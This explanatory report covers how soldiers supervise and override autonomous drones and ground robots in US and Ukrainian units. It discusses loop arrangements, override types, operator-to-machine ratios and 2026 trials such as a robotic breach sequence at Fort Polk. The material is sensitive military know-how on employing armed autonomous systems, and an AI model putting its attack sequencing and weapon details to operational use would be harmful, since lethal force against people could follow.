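# Human soldiers and the override of autonomous systems in AI-enabled elite ground forces

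## Soldiers, autonomous machines and the power to override

A human-machine formation is a military unit designed from the start for soldiers and uncrewed systems to fight together. Most of these systems are small aerial drones and uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs). The machines go ahead to scout, clear mines, carry supplies and sometimes shoot. The soldiers behind them direct and correct the machines and finish the fight. Armies hope this will put fewer people in the open at first contact, when a force meets the enemy and first comes under fire. US Army planners want to stop trading "blood for first contact", as Ryseff recounted in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (2024). Airborne, assault and special operations units are among the first to try the idea.

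Suppose a rifle squad is moving into a village behind a UGV with a machine gun, a camera and software that searches the camera's images for armed people. The vehicle reaches a two-storey house about a minute ahead of the squad, and its camera picks up a person in an upper window holding something long and thin. The software compares the image with patterns from its training data and returns a middling score for "person with a rifle", but the object might be a broom. The squad leader has heard from a neighbour that a family stayed behind in that house, which is information the vehicle's sensors cannot collect.

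The figure in the window is an example from *We Shot the Wrong People* by Ramos (2026), a former Ranger platoon leader, who pairs it with a child crouched by a road who could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He argues that software computes probabilities and cannot supply the judgement such scenes demand, however much data engineers feed it. He criticises Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, among others, for treating this gap as temporary. But his own experience shows that human control does not guarantee the right decision. In Afghanistan in 2009, his snipers, his machine-gun team and the radio intercepts all pointed to the same place. He authorised fire, his men engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks that software flagging contradictions between the feeds might have changed the outcome. The squad leader's contribution in the village depends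 on how much of the work the machine does by itself.

### From remote operation to autonomous action

In remote operation, a person steers the machine continuously over a radio or cable link. A soldier with a handset can drive the vehicle up to a house, aim its gun and fire. Armies have used bomb-disposal robots for decades, according to *Uncrewed Ground Systems* by the London defence institute RUSI. Operators need not be close to their machines. One Ukrainian operator, call sign Akim, directs supply and evacuation runs from a basement less than 10 km from the front, according to UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission*. Operators must concentrate for long periods, and a mistake can make the mission fail. They also lose control of the machine if the signal drops.

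Under supervision, a person sets the task, watches the machine carry it out and steps in when needed. The clearest real case is a supply run announced in October 2026 by Ukraine's Lava regiment, a National Guard drone unit. According to h.ua's *Наземний робот зі ШІ пройшов 93% маршруту на Харківському напрямку* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, a special UGV first drove the route and scanned it with a laser to build a three-dimensional model. The cargo vehicle then followed that model, using its cameras to pick out the road, the verge and obstacles. An operator could correct the path or set the speed on a given stretch but did not have to steer constantly.

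A machine acts autonomously when it does a task without needing a person to take part once the task has started. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". A semi-autonomous one engages only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. The distinction depends on who or what selects the targets, not on whether the machine drives itself.

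One vehicle can have different levels of autonomy for different functions. It may drive itself to a house but need a soldier to fire its gun, so calling it "autonomous" or "remote-controlled" tells a reader little unless the function is named. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes how a Ukrainian naval drone landed an armed UGV on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit in July 2026. The UGV's gun was on a remotely operated mount with AI-assisted targeting.

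Three phrases about a "loop" describe where the person stands in the decision to fire:

- With a human in the loop, the machine cannot fire until a person acts. If the squad leader does nothing, the person in the window lives.
- With a human on the loop, the machine can fire unless a person stops it. If the squad leader does nothing, the gun may go off.
- With the human out of the loop, the machine fires and nobody is watching, or nobody can intervene in time.

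"In the loop" roughly matches the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" its operator-supervised one, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The Department of Defense counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous because they can fire without the operator, even though the operator can intervene. This label can mislead, since many people would call the same weapons "human-controlled".

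The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe how an army chooses to use a machine as much as what the machine can do. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to fly a whole mission with an operator on the loop. But according to Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that a person still made the final decision on each target. A change of orders or settings could move the same drone from one arrangement to the other.

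American doctrine may be moving that way. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a targeting publication the Pentagon revised in April 2026 contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

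### Where the machines stood in late 2026

Most ground robots in combat still had the lowest level of autonomy, even in Ukraine, which has the highest reported use of them. *Ukraine's Uncrewed Air and Ground Systems Teaming Marks a Watershed Moment* (Boyer, 2025) describes a December 2024 attack on Russian positions in which Ukraine's Khartiia brigade used drones and armed ground robots, all remote-controlled. Mick Ryan, a military writer who has studied human-machine teams since 2018, also writes that the vehicles used in the fighting near Lyptsi that month needed human operators.

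Little had changed in principle by the spring of 2026, when the summary of the Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series* stated that "full autonomy is not the current reality", least of all for lethal decisions. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, reports that partial autonomy has advanced mainly in the air and that people still oversee the decision to engage. Ukrainian intelligence has, however, described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that can reportedly find, select and strike a target without an operator.

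Conflicting reports of the Lava run show why claims of a breakthrough need careful reading. UNIAN and UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* reported nearly 20 km without human intervention. But h.ua and 24 Канал's *Уперше український НРК з ШІ здійснив місію в бойових умовах* (2026) report that the robot drove itself for 93% of a 20 km route and the operator took over for 1.4 km. The regiment, distance and month all match, so these are almost certainly accounts of the same run. The version with the takeover is more believable because nobody had an obvious reason to invent one, and it classes the run as supervised operation.

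It is also unclear who was first. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, reported in December that a manufacturer claimed a world first for a separate 17-hour route. Weeks earlier, the company had called its own summer mission only "maybe" the first. Either way, these events are rare compared with the 31,398 ground-robot supply and evacuation missions that Ukrainian forces recorded in October 2026, about a thousand a day.

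Armed missions are a small share of ground-robot work. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has its own ground-robot battalion, roughly 95% of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and about 2% are combat, according to Bidochko. The combat missions draw the headlines, but they do not always succeed. In November 2026, Axe reported in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* on an attack that Russian drones defeated. "Zero soldiers" in such a headline means that no soldiers advanced with the robots, though people may still have been controlling them.

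### Four ways to override a machine

An override is a human action that stops, changes or replaces what an autonomous system is doing or recommending. The term first applies when a person supervises the system, because under pure remote operation the person controls every move and there is nothing to override.

Back at the house, the squad leader has up to four options. She can stop the machine, making the gun safe or halting the vehicle. She can redirect it, for example by sending it to the back door while the software still drives. She can take manual control, so that the vehicle is remotely operated for as long as she or her operator holds the handset. Or she can order an action that the software has blocked. If the software has locked the gun because the score is too low, and the person in the window is now shooting at her squad, she may want the gun to fire anyway.

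The Lava operator used two forms of override during an ordinary supply run, redirecting the machine to correct its path and controlling it manually for a 1.4 km stretch.

Not every system offers all four. An override that can only stop an action is a veto. The official definition of an operator-supervised weapon provides only for this power, by which operators can "intervene and terminate engagements" before unacceptable damage occurs. Ordering a blocked action is different because it removes a safeguard. The squad leader may lose a soldier to the rifleman upstairs if she wrongly stops the gun, and she may kill the family if she wrongly unlocks it. Designers could reasonably make the stop button easy to reach and require more steps to unlock the gun. But a system that people can only stop could also endanger soldiers in an ambush, and the Department of Defense states explicitly that reducing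 failures does not mean never engaging targets.

### Operating limits

An override is most likely to matter at the edge of a machine's operating limits, the conditions for which it was designed and tested. Outside those conditions, its behaviour is not assured. A vehicle may be reliable on dry tracks in daylight, against the kinds of target in its test data, but its reliability in snow or smoke is uncertain.

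Russian troops have surrendered to ground robots of the 3rd Assault Brigade. According to the brigade's account, relayed by Defense One (2026), one explosive robot had already destroyed a dugout and another was approaching when the survivors announced their surrender, and aerial drones then led them to Ukrainian lines. If the second robot had been running software that recognised only dugouts and uniforms, it could not have told that the soldiers were surrendering, because they were still in uniform. Its sensors would have been working properly and it would have given no warning, so a person would have had to notice the surrender and call the robot off.

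A jammed sensor causes a different problem. Suppose the vehicle's gun may fire only inside a box on the map, and enemy jamming corrupts the satellite signal that gives the vehicle its position. The software may then misplace both the vehicle and the box by a street. Software can detect some faults, for instance when the signal vanishes, and then halt or ask for help. A false signal that looks genuine is harder to detect. Such interference is routine in Ukraine, where one corps set up ground radio beacons to keep its drones flying through heavy GPS jamming, as Ryan describes.

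The Department of Defense lists jamming, spoofing (feeding a system false signals), decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure. Nobody can write a complete test for unanticipated situations, and these are also where people may have the most to offer. Ryseff gives the example of software that finds a battalion of enemy vehicles in an image but does not understand why their commander put them there.

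### Elite formations and why they go first

An elite formation is a unit of specially selected or trained soldiers, such as airborne, ranger, special operations or dedicated assault troops. The label does not mean that the unit is better at everything.

These units are well suited to testing new machines. Their soldiers have passed a selection that many candidates fail, and they usually get more time to train, so they can spend weeks learning an unfinished machine. The units are small, so an army can equip one with a few dozen prototypes instead of thousands. Their tasks are dangerous enough that even an unreliable robot may be worth having. US Special Operations Command also has budget and buying powers that help, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has described these as a model for a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous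 Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that one of the two people leading the planning for that command is a Navy SEAL who earlier led the development of uncrewed systems in a special warfare unit.

The pattern is not universal. Commandos raided Kinburn Spit in 2024, but the 123rd Brigade landed the armed robot there two years later. In a long war with too few soldiers, units all along a front can receive robots before elite units finish testing them.

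When elite units are the first to use robots, their results are hard to interpret, because a hand-picked platoon might have done well with any equipment. To isolate the robots' effect, an army would need to compare that platoon with a similar one without robots and an ordinary one with them. Published figures seldom allow even a rough comparison. Ukraine's Artan special operations unit said that its ground robots rescued 45 troops and delivered more than 41 tonnes of supplies in the summer of 2026, but it did not disclose how many vehicles or journeys that took, according to London Loves Business' *The machines taking the bullets*. These figures show that the unit used robots a great deal, but they are not enough to calculate its success rate, let alone the rate a conscript battalion should expect.

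Lack of familiarity is another obstacle. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025) says that in the best small units one soldier can recognise another in the dark by silhouette and gait. Ryseff thinks soldiers need a similar feel for their machines, which they can get only by working with them repeatedly in realistic conditions. A unit with high turnover and a crowded training calendar will struggle to build it. Methods that suit one country's troops also may not suit another's. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* says it is "not axiomatic" that NATO troops preparing for a counter-attack should copy Ukrainian units that are wearing down an attacker from defensive positions.

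### Starting a fight and widening one

People who worry that robots will make war more likely often use "escalation" to mean two different things. The first is the decision to start fighting, which depends on the threshold for using force, the point at which leaders judge that fighting is worth the expected losses. The second, stricter meaning is that an existing fight becomes more violent, spreads to new places, or draws in new weapons or parties, to a degree that at least one side considers a serious step. This kind of escalation is inadvertent when it results from acts that nobody intended to affect the opponent in that way.

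The number of clashes and how far they escalate need not rise together. Because a wrecked robot leaves no grieving family, a government that uses robots could start more small clashes, while each one stays small. Or leaders could be as reluctant as ever to start a fight, but a fight between fast machines could then move too quickly for them to control.

Suppose the village is on a disputed border, and ministers who would not have risked a rifle squad alone agree to the operation because a robotic vehicle will go in first. The vehicle has lowered the threshold for using force. It then fires at the window and kills a border guard, and the other side responds by shelling the squad's base. The escalation is inadvertent if nobody in command meant to provoke it. The squad leader's override might have prevented the shot, but it gave her no say in the ministers' decision to send the vehicle.

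## How a human-machine platoon is organised and how many machines it can run

The US Army began building its first human-machine infantry platoon in September 2023 at Fort Moore, Georgia. It gave the job to A Company, 1st Battalion, 29th Infantry Regiment, which tries out new equipment and tactics for the rest of the Army. *Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) describes how the company formed the platoon and used it in exercises. Young commanded the company, so he is describing his own unit, though he and Winstead are open about what went wrong.

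The company designed this trial platoon around the soldiers it could spare and the machines that industry and Army laboratories could supply. Young and Winstead present it as the smallest structure likely to be effective. The design had a headquarters and two squads, each with its own drones and ground robots, but for the live exercises the company regrouped the machines into an air section and a ground section.

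### Eighteen soldiers and their machines

All 18 members were infantry soldiers.

| Part of the platoon | Soldiers | Jobs | Machines and vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 4 | Platoon leader; platoon sergeant; radio operator, who also drives the leader; driver for the sergeant | Two light trucks |
| Air section | 5 | Staff sergeant in charge; four soldiers in a "hunter" team and a "killer" team | One medium-range scout drone; one armed drone; loitering munitions; one light truck |
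| Ground section | 9 | Staff sergeant in charge; three team leaders, who fire the robots' guns; three robot operators; two robot-dog operators | Three armed UGVs; two robot dogs; two short-range scout drones; one light truck |

The armed UGV, called ORIGIN, is a small load carrier fitted with an autonomy kit and a remotely operated weapon mount. In the exercises it usually carried a machine gun. It can instead carry a smoke generator, a camera on a mast, a tethered drone or a launcher for loitering munitions (drones that circle, then dive into a target and explode). Operators remotely steered the robot dogs, which carried cameras but no weapons.

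The soldiers could operate all of this equipment after about a week, with the manufacturers' technicians at hand, and could deal with its faults after about two weeks. Learning to fight with it took longer. Leaders first walked through attacks without troops to practise the timing, and then the platoon fought exercises against an opposing force that could act freely. The last exercise was in March 2024 at the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California, where the platoon served under a cavalry squadron and then a parachute infantry battalion.

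### An attack in three lines

If an infantry company attacked a village with this platoon in support, the aerial drones would be farthest forward, followed by the ground robots and then the soldiers. Army planners call these three lines the forward line of robotics (air), the forward line of robotics (ground) and the forward line of own troops. The drone operators would stay behind the soldiers' line for protection.

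The air section has to stop its truck to launch the scout drone. It can then drive on while the hunter team flies the drone along the route and over places where the company commander expects to find the enemy. If the drone finds a machine-gun position, the killer team can attack the position before any soldier comes within range. The team's armed drone drops up to four munitions, each about as powerful as an 81 mm mortar round, and its loitering munitions can dive on the position. The scout drone stays overhead to check the damage.

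The three ORIGINs now drive towards the village ahead of the riflemen. Their section leader directs them much as an infantry leader directs machine-gun teams, controlling the rate of fire so that the defenders are always under fire from somewhere. An ORIGIN cannot drive with its mast raised or its tethered drone flying, so it sees poorly into dips and behind walls while moving. The robot-dog operators therefore put their dogs aside and fly short-range drones over the hidden ground.

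When a rifle squad assaults a house, a robot-dog operator goes with it. The robot goes first, and the operator tells the squad what is behind a wall or up the stairs.

An urban assault staged at Fort Moore in 2023 used even more machines. General James Rainey, then head of Army Futures Command, told how 20 soldiers and four robotic vehicles crossed open ground behind smoke that the robots had laid, Military Times reported. Vehicles with tethered drones jammed the enemy's signals and extended the soldiers' own network. Some drones set down small camera robots on the roofs, while others flew in through windows and sent back a plan of the rooms.

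Young and Winstead write that the air section destroyed entire platoons and armoured vehicles before a soldier fired a shot, and that the ground robots drew fire away from people. They give no figures for either claim. Exercises are also easier on robots than combat is, because the opposing force is not really trying to destroy them.

### What went wrong

One of the main problems was that soldiers in the lead rifle platoon often opened fire too early, before the ORIGINs had drawn the enemy's fire. This defeats the purpose of sending robots first, because defenders who come under rifle fire will shoot back at the riflemen. Young and Winstead do not explain why this happened. One likely reason is that a rifleman who sees an enemy can fire within a second or two, while a robot's gunner must first find the same person on a screen. Whatever the cause, commanders have to plan the gap between the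 robots and the soldiers, and riflemen have to practise holding their fire.

Ground robots also could not go far from their operators. At Fort Irwin the platoon found that a drone could relay the radio signal and let the robots go farther forward. Young and Winstead would like another aircraft just for this job. A drone relaying signals may be in the wrong place to scout, and somebody has to launch the relay drone, watch it and change its batteries.

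Every machine needs a radio link, and the platoon's own radios, drones and robots can interfere with one another even without enemy jamming. Staffs from platoon to brigade level have to allocate frequencies, assign aircraft set heights and times to keep drones clear of crewed aircraft, and plan power so that robots still have charge when the fighting starts. Peacetime training is also harder to arrange, because a commander who has booked land now needs airspace and several kinds of frequency permission as well.

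### Nine soldiers, five machines

Each of the three ORIGINs takes two soldiers, an operator and a gunner. Two more soldiers can each run a robot dog or a drone, but not both at once, and the staff sergeant directs everyone. The nine people in the ground section can therefore run about five machines at a time, which is nearly two people per machine. The air section's five members could run three machines if they kept a scout drone, an armed drone and a loitering munition in the air together, which is slightly fewer people per machine. Counting the four people in the headquarters, the platoon would then have 18 people for eight machines.

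So the platoon saves few soldiers. A machine-gun team on foot usually has three members, and an ORIGIN with a similar gun takes two. The gain is that those two can be under cover, some distance behind the gun.

This ratio matters more as robots get cheaper. Brigadier General Anthony Gibbs runs the Army's mission autonomy office, which opened in February 2026 to make uncrewed systems from different suppliers work together. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up*, he describes units using one operator for each system, without a network or common control. The Army has also wound down its main programme for large robotic combat vehicles because they were expensive and small attack drones could destroy them. It now wants cheap machines that it can afford to lose. These are useful in large numbers, but a platoon that needs an operator for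 each one will not have enough people to run them.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can run without neglecting any of them. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed it as a measure in 2003. It depends on two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can work acceptably with nobody attending to it. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to spend on it before turning to something else. In its basic form:

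fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a ground robot can follow a track for 90 seconds before it needs help, and its operator needs 30 seconds to check the camera and set the next stretch of the route. While that robot drives alone, the operator can attend to three others for 30 seconds each, then return to the first just as its 90 seconds run out. The fan-out is 90/30 + 1, or 4.

This only works if the robots need help in turn. In practice two will often need it together, and one of them has to wait. Mary Cummings, an engineer then at MIT who studied people controlling several drones, worked with colleagues later that decade on a version that includes waiting time (WT):

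fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each robot waits 30 seconds on average, the fan-out falls to 90/60 + 1, or 2.5. The operator can run two robots properly, or three while sometimes neglecting one. Each added robot also lengthens the queue, so the others wait longer.

Under remote operation the neglect time is close to zero, and both formulas give a fan-out of one. An ORIGIN's fan-out in the exercises was below one because it needed two people, a case the formulas do not cover. Better driving software might double the neglect time in the example to 180 seconds, and a better control screen might halve the interaction time to 15 seconds. With no waiting, either change alone would raise the fan-out from 4 to 7.

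### What the formulas leave out under fire

Both formulas use averages, which can understate the demand on an operator during an ambush. If four robots come under fire together and each needs 30 seconds of attention, the last one waits 90 seconds, which may be long enough to lose it. Neglect time also shrinks in a fight. A robot that could follow a track alone for 90 seconds may need new instructions every 15 seconds under fire. The basic formula then gives 15/30 + 1, or 1.5 robots per operator, so a platoon staffed for the approach march may have too few operators in battle.

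Some kinds of neglect are also much worse than others. A stopped supply robot causes a delay of a few minutes, but someone may die if a gun is left unwatched. The formulas make no distinction between the two. They also suit an operator who sits at a console with nothing else to do. A soldier near the front has to move, listen to the radio and stay alive, and if that soldier is hit, several robots lose their operator at once.

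An Army trial with robotic combat vehicles shows how much this other work can matter. A platoon started with two control vehicles for four robots, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. The soldiers found that they needed a third control vehicle to work effectively and operate across different radio networks. They also had to learn how to talk to one another while reporting to their company commander. A cavalry unit from Fort Cavazos, Texas, then reorganised to use three control vehicles for four robots. The ratio fell from two robots per control vehicle to about 1.3, partly because of radio work that neither formula includes.

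A shortage of control vehicles can also limit tactics. In a 2020 RAND wargame described by DVIDS, each control vehicle could run only two robots, and the players could not mass their robots against an enemy position. In the next round, the robots could manoeuvre, find targets and fire without human intervention, and they "never failed to do what the players wanted". That round is useful for judging what perfect robots would be worth, but not for deciding how many imperfect ones a soldier can supervise.

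Each soldier can run more machines when the machines' jobs are simpler. DVIDS's *75th Field Artillery Brigade Leads Continuous Transformation at Project Convergence* describes a 2026 artillery trial in which a small crew in one vehicle directed a robotic rocket launcher and a robotic ammunition carrier. An officer in the battalion said a section chief could "theoretically" run several launchers this way. A launcher mostly has to follow another vehicle, stop and fire at coordinates, so it can probably be left alone for much longer than a robot in a village street.

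### The Army's simulation of September 2026

The Army Research Laboratory has tested a mixed air and ground formation in a two-week simulation. In the study, dated 30 September 2026, 13 soldiers ran a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, one of the Army's planned new rotorcraft and a shared supply of "launched effects", small drones that vehicles and aircraft send out ahead of them. People controlled the opposing force. According to Military Times, the researchers found that the soldiers adapted quickly and worked out effective ways to coordinate. Their subjective workload (how hard they felt they were working) stayed stable as the missions became more complex.

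This is better evidence than a demonstration because the enemy could react and the effect on the soldiers was measured. But the stable workload is hard to interpret. The soldiers gained practice over the two weeks, which could have offset the harder missions, and people can feel comfortable while missing things on a screen. The result supports the claim that a well-staffed crew can coordinate air and ground machines in a simulator without feeling overwhelmed. It does not show that one person can run many machines, because there were 13 soldiers for only a handful of them.

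Another study from the same laboratory looked at robots doing reconnaissance and screening, which means watching for the enemy ahead of or beside a larger force. It identified trust between soldiers and robots, communications, shared understanding and mental load as subjects for more research. All of these are harder to manage when an enemy jams the radios.

In a Modern War Institute article of 29 September 2026, Dave Rowland, a retired Army colonel, and Brian Hester, a retired command sergeant major, argue that autonomy will change how a brigade fights only when the brigade has enough machines doing enough different jobs, and that it cannot reach those numbers if each vehicle needs a soldier at the controls. They expect soldiers to progress from operating one system to supervising several, then to coordinating mixed teams, and eventually to leading autonomous formations through mission command,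 which means telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. Gibbs similarly wants units to task a group of robots "much like they do a manned formation".

In terms of fan-out, Rowland and Hester hope for a very long neglect time. But mission command depends on subordinates who notice when the plan no longer fits the situation, and a sergeant is much better at that than current software. Rowland and Hester want the Army to start training with large numbers of existing machines before the technology is perfect. Brigades would do this at their home bases, so that failures come to light before the brigades go to the Army's big training centres.

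### Specialist units or robots in every unit

An army with few skilled operators can group them in their own units or spread them, with their machines, through ordinary companies and squads. Ukraine and Russia have built separate brigades and whole forces for uncrewed systems. Major General Christopher Norrie, the acting commander of US Army Europe and Africa, said in September 2026 that the US Army had chosen "to decentralize; to accelerate learning across all units". The Army wants to give squads one-way attack drones soon, according to Military Times' *LaNeve to industry* (2026).

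The first argument for specialist units is that the technology changes quickly. Ryan (2026), in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, as saying that a new drone technology sometimes arrives before an army has finished buying the previous one. A unit that works only with uncrewed systems has a better chance of keeping up. Ryan also thinks that a single organisation could make better use of the data, radio links and software these systems share, and work more closely with manufacturers. The Fort Moore platoon's troubles with frequencies, airspace and power also support using specialists, because managing these requires people who do it every day.

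The same platoon is also an argument for spreading robots across units. Its riflemen fired too early, and a specialist unit arriving the night before an attack cannot fix that, however good its operators are, because the riflemen need to have trained with the robots too. RAND makes a related point about headquarters in its 2025 report for Army Futures Command. The best staffs absorb their commander's style and needs over time, and AI systems will have to fit into these established teams. RAND expects civilian experience of pairing people with AI to help, but only after substantial adaptation to military conditions, and warns that AI that is impressive in other settings will not necessarily transfer smoothly to the Army. Infantry soldiers at Fort Moore learned the controls in a week, which is another reason to doubt that every operator must be a specialist.

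Young and Winstead propose a middle option, in which each infantry battalion has its own permanent robotics platoon. The platoon could split into two nearly equal halves to support different companies. It could also lend out its air or ground machines separately, though they think this works less well. The battalion's riflemen would train with the platoon regularly, and the platoon would still be large enough to look after its own machines.

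### The 173rd Airborne's drone battalion

The US Army tried a larger specialist unit with the 173rd Airborne Brigade, which is based in Italy and Germany. In November 2025 it assigned about 600 of the brigade's soldiers to act as a dedicated drone formation, the Unmanned Assault Battalion, according to DefenseScoop. *Soldiers from the 173rd Airborne Brigade transition* (Sanchez, 2026) records that in January 2026 the brigade deactivated a cavalry squadron and revived the 3rd Battalion, 504th Parachute Infantry Regiment, in its place. The revived unit's name was the drone battalion's formal name, according to GovConWire's *Army Drone Battalion to Refocus on Airborne Infantry Role*. The Army wanted the battalion to turn lessons from Ukraine into drone and ground-robot tactics that a whole brigade could use.

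The brigade was a sensible place to try this. By May 2025 its soldiers were already designing and building attack drones in a workshop at their Italian base and had experimented with AI and jam-resistant drones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army will shut down a unit in Europe* (2026). But in August 2026 the Army announced that the battalion would become ordinary airborne infantry again after an exercise in Germany.

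Officials have given different reasons. Two anonymous officials told reporters that General Christopher LaNeve, the Army's acting chief of staff, had ordered the change. LaNeve took over after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed General Randy George in April, and the battalion had been George's idea. The Wall Street Journal linked the decision to LaNeve's "back-to-basics" approach. A third official said that the Army had always planned to review the battalion's future after the exercises in Germany, but that under George most people had expected its drone work to continue.

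Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, told reporters on 9 September that the battalion was never going to be permanent. According to MeriTalk's *Army Returning Experimental Drone Battalion to Infantry Role*, he said the plan was for the soldiers to test uncrewed systems for six or seven months, pass on what they learned and then receive the rest of their infantry equipment. Miller argued that the Army can't spread the lessons if it keeps this work in one place.

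Both accounts can be partly true. The Army may well have planned a review, and a new chief may then have decided differently than his predecessor would have. Miller's claim that the ending was settled from the start is less convincing. He made it after the decision had drawn criticism, and GovConWire reports that the Army had set no time limit on the mission. Members of Congress who had supported the battalion also understood it differently, describing it in a letter published by Senator Shaheen's office as a dedicated force that could deploy wherever drones were needed and was ideally placed to learn from Ukraine.

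Neither side claims that the battalion performed badly, so the decision is better evidence of what LaNeve thinks an airborne battalion is for than of whether a drone battalion works. Military Times' *US Army to end experimental drone battalion in Europe* (2026) reports that he stressed the "fundamentals of Soldiering" in a strategy paper published around the same time. The unit's martial identity may matter too. An essay in Ares & Athena's *Organisational design*, from a British Army research centre, argues that working with machines can both build and break down that identity. Paratroopers who spend time at a drone workbench have less time for parachuting and infantry training.

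### What the US Army plans next

Within weeks, the Army ordered more specialised robot units. On 1 October 2026 the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, signed a memo creating a command for autonomous systems. According to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026), he asked for autonomous systems to reach units by fiscal 2028, including combat vehicles, artillery, reconnaissance systems and machines that clear minefields. He also told the Army's personnel office to add drone and robotics specialists to all units that could use them. The Army already has two such jobs, enlisted drone operator and warrant officer robotics technician.

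LaNeve announced on 13 October that the Futures and Concepts Command would take on the work and be renamed the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. Its first tasks include trials in corps, the Army's largest field formations. MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing* (2026) lists trials of an autonomous armoured reconnaissance company in III Corps, a breaching company in V Corps, and an artillery battery and a watercraft company in I Corps. XVIII Airborne Corps will test companies of uncrewed aircraft for surveillance and transport.

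The Army is giving small drones to every squad while testing whole companies built around larger machines. Telle named six types of unit for early attention: aviation, armour, artillery, supply, engineers and training. Infantry is not among them, but it may follow, since the memo covers at least six types, according to Military Times.

The Army's rapid-capabilities office planned to field a first human-machine platoon, the one closest to the Fort Moore design, in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. It was to come in infantry and armoured versions, according to Shephard Media's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years*. The armoured version is further from ready. In 2023 Rainey said that early work with mechanised troops would concentrate on defence, because the robots could not keep up with the vehicles. He also outlined adding four robots, ten soldiers and a couple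 of armoured carriers to a company of 14 tanks. That is two and a half extra soldiers per robot, though some of them would presumably crew the carriers.

The Army has made plans of this kind before. When Gibbs presented his office in Detroit, a man who had worked on Army robotics for years asked him whether it was "just another reset". Gibbs pointed to better technology, more urgent needs and private investment, which he put at $49 billion for defence and dual-use technology in 2025. Money can help supply the machines, but it does not determine how many a soldier can run. The first assessment of the Army's new robotic breaching equipment, planned for early 2027, may provide some evidence on that question, because the Army wants those machines to clear obstacles under fire while their operators are out of sight.

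### Britain and Russia

Britain's best-known project in this area, THESEUS, concerns autonomous supply. *The Road Ahead* (2025), a report on US ground autonomy from Harvard's Belfer Center, discusses it alongside Russia's experience. After failures of the Uran-9, a heavily armed robotic vehicle, Russia moved on to simpler adaptations at the front. The report recommends that the Pentagon stop buying crewed ground systems immediately and deploy autonomous vehicles at scale. That advice is easier to carry out with supply trucks than with assault robots, because a truck can often use a route that someone has already checked.

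The Ukrainian supply run described earlier gives a rough idea of the difference. The robot drove itself for 18.6 km and the operator took over for 1.4 km. If time in control was proportional to distance and the operator did nothing else, NT/IT would be about 13, and one person could in theory run 14 such vehicles. Nobody has shown that this is possible. The operator may have been watching the whole way, and the estimate would change if a drone found even one of the 14. Even so, the figure is far above what the ground section at Fort Moore could manage with guns and robot dogs in a village with many corners.

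## What soldiers do when robots make first contact

Two operations in 2026 show in some detail what soldiers still do when robots go in first. In April an American brigade practised breaking through a defended obstacle with drones and ground robots ahead of its infantry. From March to October a Ukrainian army corps did something similar in combat, on a much larger scale.

### A robotic breach at Fort Polk

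The American unit was the 3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team of the 101st Airborne Division, which specialises in helicopter assault. The brigade was on a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, described the exercise in Breaking Defense's *How one US Army brigade is learning to sacrifice robots*. Bell said the most dangerous point in an infantry battalion's fight is the breach, when it opens a gap in mines and wire that defenders cover with fire. He wanted robots to have killed every defender before a rifleman reached the gap.

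The attack went in this order:

1. Soldiers fixed two small drones to a larger carrier drone and sent it against the enemy's jammers. The carrier stood in for a hardened attack munition.
2. Five waves of five small drones followed. Some waves attacked bunkers, vehicles and simulated fighting positions, and others dropped smoke.
3. Two UGVs drove up with 28-pound explosive charges, which soldiers set off remotely to blow openings in the mined wire.
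4. The infantry, whom Bell had held back until then, went through.

That adds up to 27 small drones and 56 pounds of breaching explosive. Soldiers in the brigade built the drones, called Abe-101s, for about $750 each, so the 27 would have cost roughly $20,000. Bell's price excludes extras such as night vision and terminal guidance, which steers a drone in its last moments of flight. He thinks of the drones as artillery shells and wants their cost to stay competitive with that of shells. He also wants 1,000 a week, which is more than his soldiers can make. He estimated that the Army's divisions together need about two million a year.

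Each drone needed its own operator, so a wave of five required five soldiers. Bell wants one soldier to be able to operate 15 to 30. The brigade tried three drones per soldier in a separate exercise during the same rotation, and Bell said it "didn't work that well". His reconnaissance company has since flown three to five per operator in Montana with fewer problems. He also wants sturdier UGVs that do not get stuck on rough ground, and more practice for the soldiers who drive them.

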